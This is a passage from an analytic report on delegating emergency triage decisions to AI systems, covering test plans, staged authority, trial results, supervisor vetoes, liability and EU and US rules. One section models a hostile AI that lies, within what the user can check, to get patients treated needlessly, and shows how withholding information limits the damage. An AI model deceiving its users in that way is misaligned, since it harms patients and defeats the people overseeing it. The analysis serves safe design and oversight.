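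| Handing over | Staged disasters with busy medics | More dangerous errors in total than medics make without the system |

The first two tests can take place in trauma units, where the robot observes arriving patients while staff treat them as usual. The staged disasters add smoke and rubble, but a service can afford only a few, so they provide much weaker evidence.

Good results on one test can't make up for failure on another. Suppose the system recognises the danger to 299 of the 300 severely injured patients and passes every other test. It places the last patient, a woman bleeding into her abdomen, in the minor category with 95% confidence and doesn't hand her over. Its success rate is 99.7%, but with one failure in 300 cases the true failure rate could be as high as 1.6%, so the system fails. The engineers can correct the fault and retest it on 300 new patients. The service should limit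 the number of attempts, because a system with a true failure rate of 1% has a 22% chance of passing the first test at least once in five tries.

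## Giving a system authority by stages

Even a system that passes every test in the plan above could make a dangerous error in nearly 1% of severely injured patients. Medics make such errors too. An emergency service therefore has to find out, without putting patients at risk, which decisions would go better if it delegated them to the system.

### When delegation is rational

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) weighs three things together: how closely a system's values match those of the person delegating, how accurate its beliefs are, and its reach, meaning the actions available to it. People already accept some misalignment for the sake of competence, as when they hire a financial adviser whose fees they would rather not pay.

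If the person and the system would face the same decisions, the person should delegate when the system's mistakes would do less expected harm than the person's own. The person's values determine what counts as a mistake and how bad it is.

Suppose a commander who counts everyone's gain equally expects to make 100 decisions about where to send a medic. In 90 of them, one choice is clearly right and the wrong choice loses 0.3 expected survivors. The other ten are contested cases like the earlier one, in which treating A adds 0.40 expected survivors and treating B and C adds 0.45. An exhausted medic who shares the commander's values gets 75% of the clear cases right. The system gets 85% of them right, but it picks A in all ten contested cases because it gives extra weight to the worst-off.

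| | Loss in 90 clear cases | Loss in 10 contested cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medic | 90 × 0.25 × 0.3 = 6.75 | 0 | 6.75 |
| System | 90 × 0.15 × 0.3 = 4.05 | 10 × 0.05 = 0.50 | 4.55 |

The commander should delegate to the system, even though it decides every contested case against the commander's values. With 10 clear cases and 90 contested ones, the medic would lose 0.75 and the system 4.95, so the commander should not delegate. The best arrangement for the original 100 cases is to delegate the clear ones and leave the contested ones to the medic, if the system can tell them apart and the medic has time.

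Delegating every possible problem requires far more. Even if the system shares the person's values, the person must trust its expectations completely: for any quantity, if they learn that the system expects it to be at least t, they must expect the same. Herrmann and colleagues prove that if values may differ, a person who learned what the system believes and wants would also have to agree with its ranking of any two actions. A commander has no grounds for believing this about a system that has only sorted casualties.

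Delegating a narrow decision to a system can make sense even when its judgement is obviously flawed. To adapt the paper's example about betting on rain, suppose a system reports a 60% chance of internal bleeding for every patient who is bleeding and 40% for every patient who isn't. A medic with no other information puts everyone at 50%. If the threshold for treatment is 55%, the system treats every bleeding patient and no one else, while the medic treats nobody. If the threshold is 90%, neither treats anyone. The medic therefore never does worse by delegating, although someone who knew that a 60% report always meant bleeding would treat those patients at either threshold.

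Reach can matter more than either accuracy or values. If the medic could reach only half of the 90 clear cases in time, they would make about 34 right choices and the system about 77. But greater reach also allows greater harm, because a system that can redirect every ambulance in a city can make mistakes that a system sorting one queue can't.

The calculation is only as good as the commander's estimates of accuracy, consequences and the mix of cases. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people could learn whether to delegate by trying it repeatedly, but warn that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. A service would therefore want to learn as much as it can before the system affects any patient.

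### Limiting a system that may be hostile

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers an AI that is either fully on its user's side or trying to do harm. The user knows what share of patients need a risky treatment. They give the AI one more attribute of the patients, ask how the need for treatment varies with it, and treat every group in which the AI reports that at least half need treatment. A correct treatment scores 1, a needless one scores −1, and no treatment scores 0. A hostile AI can lie, but its report must fit the known overall share.

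Suppose 30% of patients need the treatment and the user will accept needless treatment of at most 10% of patients. The user should then show the AI only an attribute that singles out 10% of patients. An honest AI can at best reveal that this whole group needs treatment, and a hostile one can at worst get the whole group treated needlessly. The hostile AI can't get the other 90% treated, because it would have to report that at least half of them need treatment. That would be 45% of all patients, and the user knows that only 30% need it.

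If q is the share singled out and m is the chance that the AI is hostile, the expected score from these best and worst cases is

q × (1 − m) − q × m = q × (1 − 2m)

A user who cares only about this average should tell the AI nothing when m is above one half and let it single out the full 30% when m is below one half. The 10% cap makes sense for someone who also wants a firm limit on the damage.

The protection is weaker when the share of patients who need treatment is closer to 50%. If 40% need treatment and the attribute divides all patients into groups of 40% and 60%, a hostile AI can report that two-thirds of the larger group need it and nobody else does. This fits the known total. The user then treats 60% of all patients, possibly without helping any of them.

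An emergency service could apply the same idea by limiting the share of casualties whose START category a system may change. The model fits triage imperfectly, since it gives equal weight to missing a patient and treating one needlessly. Withholding information can also harm patients, because the missing reading may be the pulse that reveals internal bleeding.

### Five stages of authority

A service can gather the evidence for delegation in five stages. The table shows one way to do this, using the kinds of test described earlier.

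| Stage | What the system does | Evidence needed to enter | Event that ends the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past records | Sorts old cases with known outcomes | Cases that the engineers never used for training | The test cases turn out to overlap with the training data |
| Silent running | Scores live patients, but staff don't see the scores | Fewer dangerous errors than the current protocol on past records | Accuracy falls clearly below the results on past records |
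| Advice | Shows staff a priority, and a person decides | Good accuracy and calibration on live patients | Staff decide worse with the advice than without it |
| Action subject to veto | Its priority takes effect unless someone stops it | A randomised trial in which advice improved decisions, and drills in which supervisors had time to intervene | A dangerous error above the agreed limit, or supervisors who can't keep up |
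| Action alone | Acts without a supervisor under stated conditions | Staged disasters in which casualties did better than under the realistic alternative | A stated condition no longer holds, or a sensor fails |

Withdrawing authority normally means going back one stage. A change to the software should send the system back to silent running, because the earlier results came from a different program.

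*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swedish ambulance dispatch trial that gives an example of silent running. A program scored every patient, but the team hid the scores from dispatchers in half of the cases. A committee checked whether the scores still matched patients' later condition. Early in the trial, it saw signs that the match was getting worse, and the team retrained the program on newer data.

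Silent running also allows a fair comparison with staff on the same patients. At six emergency departments in New York's Mount Sinai system, nurses and a program each predicted which patients the hospital would admit. Over 46,912 visits, the nurses were 81.6% accurate and the program 85.4%, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Hospital admission is only a rough measure of urgency, though, and this kind of comparison can't show what nurses would do if they saw the program's prediction.

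### What trials of triage tools have found

In all of the trials below, a person made the decisions with advice from the tool. The closest thing to an autonomous system in routine medicine is a tool that American regulators have cleared to diagnose diabetic eye disease without a specialist. Unlike a triage system, it doesn't choose between patients, and its patients can usually wait for a second opinion.

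The Swedish trial comes closest to disaster triage, because dispatchers had to choose which waiting patient got the first free ambulance. Spangler and colleagues studied 1,245 of these choices, all among patients nurses had given low priority. In a random half of the cases, the dispatcher saw which patient the program rated most at risk. A choice counted as correct if the ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs later scored worst on NEWS, a standard scale.

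Dispatchers chose correctly 68.3% of the time with the program and 62.5% without it, a barely significant difference (p = 0.047). Choosing at random would have scored 55.7%. The researchers warn that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing readings can make the difference insignificant. They also ended the study before reaching their planned 1,500 cases and did not test whether more patients survived.

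Some advice has no effect because staff don't act on it. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) describes a Dutch trial in which a score based on blood tests predicted death within 31 days better than doctors' intuition did (AUC 0.84, against 0.73 to 0.76). Doctors changed the treatment plan for one of the 644 patients whose score they saw, and 45 patients died in each group. The doctors had already made a preliminary plan before seeing the score, which may have made them less willing to reconsider.

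*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* describes a trial in Copenhagen in which a program listened to emergency calls and warned dispatchers of a possible cardiac arrest. According to Spangler and colleagues, the trial found no effect, and its researchers attributed this to dispatchers not following the alerts.

Better decisions don't always produce better outcomes. Healio (2024) describes a randomised trial in which AI advice on suspected heart attacks did not improve patients' outcomes, although such programs can improve diagnosis. But outside triage, Topol reports in *when medical ai is lifesaving* that alerts about heart tracings reduced deaths within 90 days by 17% in a trial of nearly 16,000 patients in Taiwan. So advice can save lives, at least when a doctor receives a specific warning and can act on it.

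The Turkish study *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports a much larger benefit for triage itself. It compared three groups of 6,000 patients and found 61% lower odds of death in the emergency department with an AI tool than with the Manchester Triage System, a common European scale. It's hard to believe that a change in triage method alone had this effect, especially as the study excluded patients who needed immediate life-saving care. Boğa describes the allocation as random in one place and as controlled for age and sex in another, and accepts that the study can't firmly establish cause.

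In *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026) followed three American emergency departments before and after the departments introduced a tool that recommends a triage level. The share of patients assigned to the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the typical stay fell by 15.6 minutes after adjustment for other changes. Some of the researchers work for Danaher and Radiometer, two medical technology companies.

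Revenue at the three departments rose by $15.4 million, mainly because they saw more patients. A hospital might therefore want to keep such a tool even if its accuracy declined, which is a good reason to set the conditions for withdrawing it in advance. Shorter stays may not require AI. Shryock (2026) reports that a simple data-driven protocol at Mayo Clinic Arizona shortened stays by 11 minutes in a trial with more than 11,000 patients.

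This is limited evidence for the later stages. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a review published in 2025, found only six studies, none of which it describes as randomised. The Swedish result could justify using that program for advice in similar dispatch centres, but it doesn't justify letting a robot make triage decisions at a bombing.

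### Oversight when seconds count

A person who can overrule a system may rely on it too much or too little. The dispatchers in Spangler and colleagues' study seem to have relied on it too little. They followed the program in 80.9% of cases, and the researchers estimate that always following it would have raised accuracy from 68.3% to 72.2%. All of that gain would come from the 19.1% of cases in which dispatchers chose someone else, so the program's choice in those cases must have been right about 20 percentage points more often than theirs. Dispatchers may have known things that vital signs don't capture, but on this measure, overruling the program lowered accuracy on average.

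Dispatchers also took little notice of the program's confidence. Its top-ranked patient was the right one in 78.5% of high-confidence cases and 67.4% of low-confidence ones, yet dispatchers followed it about equally often in both (81.7% and 80.3%). If they had always followed it when its confidence was high and otherwise kept their actual choices, accuracy would have been 71.8%, almost as high as if they had followed it every time. The researchers made these estimates after the trial, so the findings need a new test, but they suggest limiting vetoes to low-confidence cases.

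A veto can also create errors. Suppose a system gets 5% of priorities wrong, and a supervisor overrules 60% of the wrong ones and 4% of the right ones. In 1,000 decisions, the supervisor corrects 30 errors and introduces 38. The veto helps only if

(share of wrong priorities overruled) × (error rate) > (share of right priorities overruled) × (1 − error rate)

As a system improves, it becomes harder for supervisors' vetoes to do more good than harm, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to overturn by mistake. A service should therefore measure how well its supervisors use their vetoes before counting those vetoes as a safeguard.

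Time is the other constraint. Swedish dispatchers typically took 96 seconds to send the ambulance after comparing the patients when they had the program's advice, and 202 seconds when they didn't. Even 96 seconds is enough time to consult a nurse. A responder using Ten Second Triage doesn't have time for that, and a supervisor watching several robots has even less.

People can still veto a reversible choice, such as a place in the queue, after the system has acted on it. A system could therefore act at once on reversible choices and hold irreversible ones for a short, fixed time to allow a veto. For the fastest decisions, people can still supervise the conditions of use by choosing where the system may operate, declaring the weight it applies, watching its error rate and switching it off if needed.

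### Who answers for a death

Suppose a casualty at a real incident has abdominal bleeding, like the woman in the test plan. The system marks her as minor, a supervisor with two seconds to look doesn't object, and she dies. A person can fairly be held responsible only for what they had the time, information and power to change, so it would be unfair to blame the supervisor just because theirs is the only name on the record.

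Responsibility would be clearer if the service assigned it before using the system. The manufacturer would answer for a faulty sensor or for software that performs worse than promised. The service would answer for using the system outside the conditions in which it passed its tests, or for giving one supervisor twenty robots. A supervisor would answer for ignoring a clear warning. If the system correctly applied a declared weight and a patient died because another went first, the public body that chose the weight should defend that choice.

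The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation from a manufacturer for deaths and injuries caused by a defect. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A claim still depends on proving what went wrong, so the system has to record its readings, its estimates, the software version and the supervisor's actions.

The problem arises even without an autonomous system. In *Influences on trust in the use of AI-based triage*, Swedish clinicians described a chatbot that questions patients and sends staff a report. One clinician wondered whether someone would have to act if they glanced ahead at a report and found that the patient intended to jump in front of a train that night. Others felt that the reports added to their responsibilities without clear rules about who had to read them.

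### When no medic can reach the casualty

A chemical leak or continuing gunfire may keep every medic away. The system should then be compared with what would happen without it, which may be that no help arrives.

In a hypothetical case, two people are trapped behind a fire, both bleeding from the leg, and a drone can deliver one tourniquet, which a bystander can apply. The tourniquet would raise one casualty's chance of survival by 0.5 and the other's by 0.1, but nobody at the scene can tell who would benefit more.

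| Who chooses | Chance of choosing correctly | Expected survivors added |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and the drone stays away | n/a | 0 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 0.30 |
| System | 60% | 0.34 |
| Medic on a video link | 90% | 0.46 |

Delivery by even a mediocre system is much better than no delivery, but nearly all of the benefit comes from delivering the tourniquet. The system's judgement adds only 0.04 expected survivors to what a coin toss would achieve. The example therefore strongly supports letting the drone act without a medic, but only weakly supports this system's ranking. If each minute of delay reduces expected survivors by 0.05, the drone should wait for a medic who answers within two minutes, but not for one who needs three.

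The lower standard is open to abuse, because a service that is allowed to use an unproven system whenever no medic is available has a reason to employ fewer medics. So the permission should depend on conditions the service can't easily bring about, such as a fire that blocks the only entrance or a lost radio link. The permission should end as soon as a medic arrives or the link returns. Until then, the system should keep rechecking everyone and should never stop helping a living casualty because it has judged them unlikely to survive.

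### What patients, staff and soldiers ask for

The American survey mentioned earlier measured what makes people accept medical AI. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 adults to imagine having a rash and to choose between clinic visits presented in pairs. All the visits used AI but differed in six ways.

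| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
| Training data that represent the US population | No information about the data | +11.9 |
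| Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | No approval | +11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | +7.8 |

On average, then, respondents valued a clinician's presence about as much as an improvement in the AI from below a general practitioner's level to that level. The survey can't show whether people would accept a highly accurate AI alone in an emergency, because it asked about a rash, which isn't urgent, and every respondent was well enough to fill in a questionnaire. General openness to AI in health care seems to be falling. Becker's *Comfort with AI in healthcare declines as use rises* (2026) reports that 42% of American adults are open to its use in their care, down from 52% in 2024.

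In the Swedish interviews with 14 staff and 12 patients, staff wanted users to be experienced enough to question the chatbot's suggestions, and worried that clinicians would lose skills they no longer practised. At the veto stage, a supervisor who rarely sorts patients may gradually lose the ability to spot a wrong priority.

Some patients distorted their answers. One exaggerated their symptoms because they feared the chatbot would otherwise send them to a website with sleep advice. Another patient, in severe pain, was furious when it asked for a pain rating. If people learn which answers bring faster care, a system that relies on their descriptions will become less accurate, and tests on honest volunteers won't reveal this.

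The US Army has begun asking soldiers about triage devices. At its Autonomous Triage and Treatment Challenge, held at a training area in Poland from 9 to 11 May 2026, medics tested portable sensors whose software, despite the event's name, helps them decide rather than deciding for them. EIN Presswire's *The 68th Theater Medical Command hosts autonomous triage and treatment challenge* (2026) says the organisers wanted to know whether the devices gave useful information, got in the way of care and would earn soldiers' trust, but it gives no results. These are good questions for the advice stage, but trust shouldn't be enough to move a device to the next stage, since medics may trust a system that is wrong.

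### The rules on authority

The EU's AI Act lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk, along with systems that prioritise emergency calls or dispatch. Makers of such systems must manage risks, test accuracy, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, avoid over-relying on it, override it and stop it. The Act ties the degree of oversight to the risk, the setting and the system's autonomy, so it doesn't require a person to approve every priority the system assigns.

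The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses on this list. A buyer should check which date is binding, but can demand the same safeguards in a contract either way. European data protection law also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, with exceptions such as when a law authorises them with suitable safeguards. A service that wanted a system to act alone might therefore need specific legislation.

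In the United States, regulation depends mainly on whether software counts as a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support software, provided that it doesn't analyse medical images or signals and that a professional can review the reasons for its advice instead of relying mainly on it. An autonomous triage robot would fail both conditions because it reads the pulse from a camera and acts without a professional. Its maker would normally need the FDA's permission to sell it. The FDA can also approve a plan for later changes in advance, which would let engineers retrain a system, much as Spangler and colleagues retrained theirs, without a new application each time, as long as they stayed within the agreed limits.

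The AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it concerns weapons. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI are more relevant, because they hold personnel responsible for AI systems and call for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. None of these documents sets an error rate that a triage system must meet before it may act alone. The Geneva Conventions still limit the grounds on which a system may rank the wounded, but an army would have to set the standard of accuracy itself.
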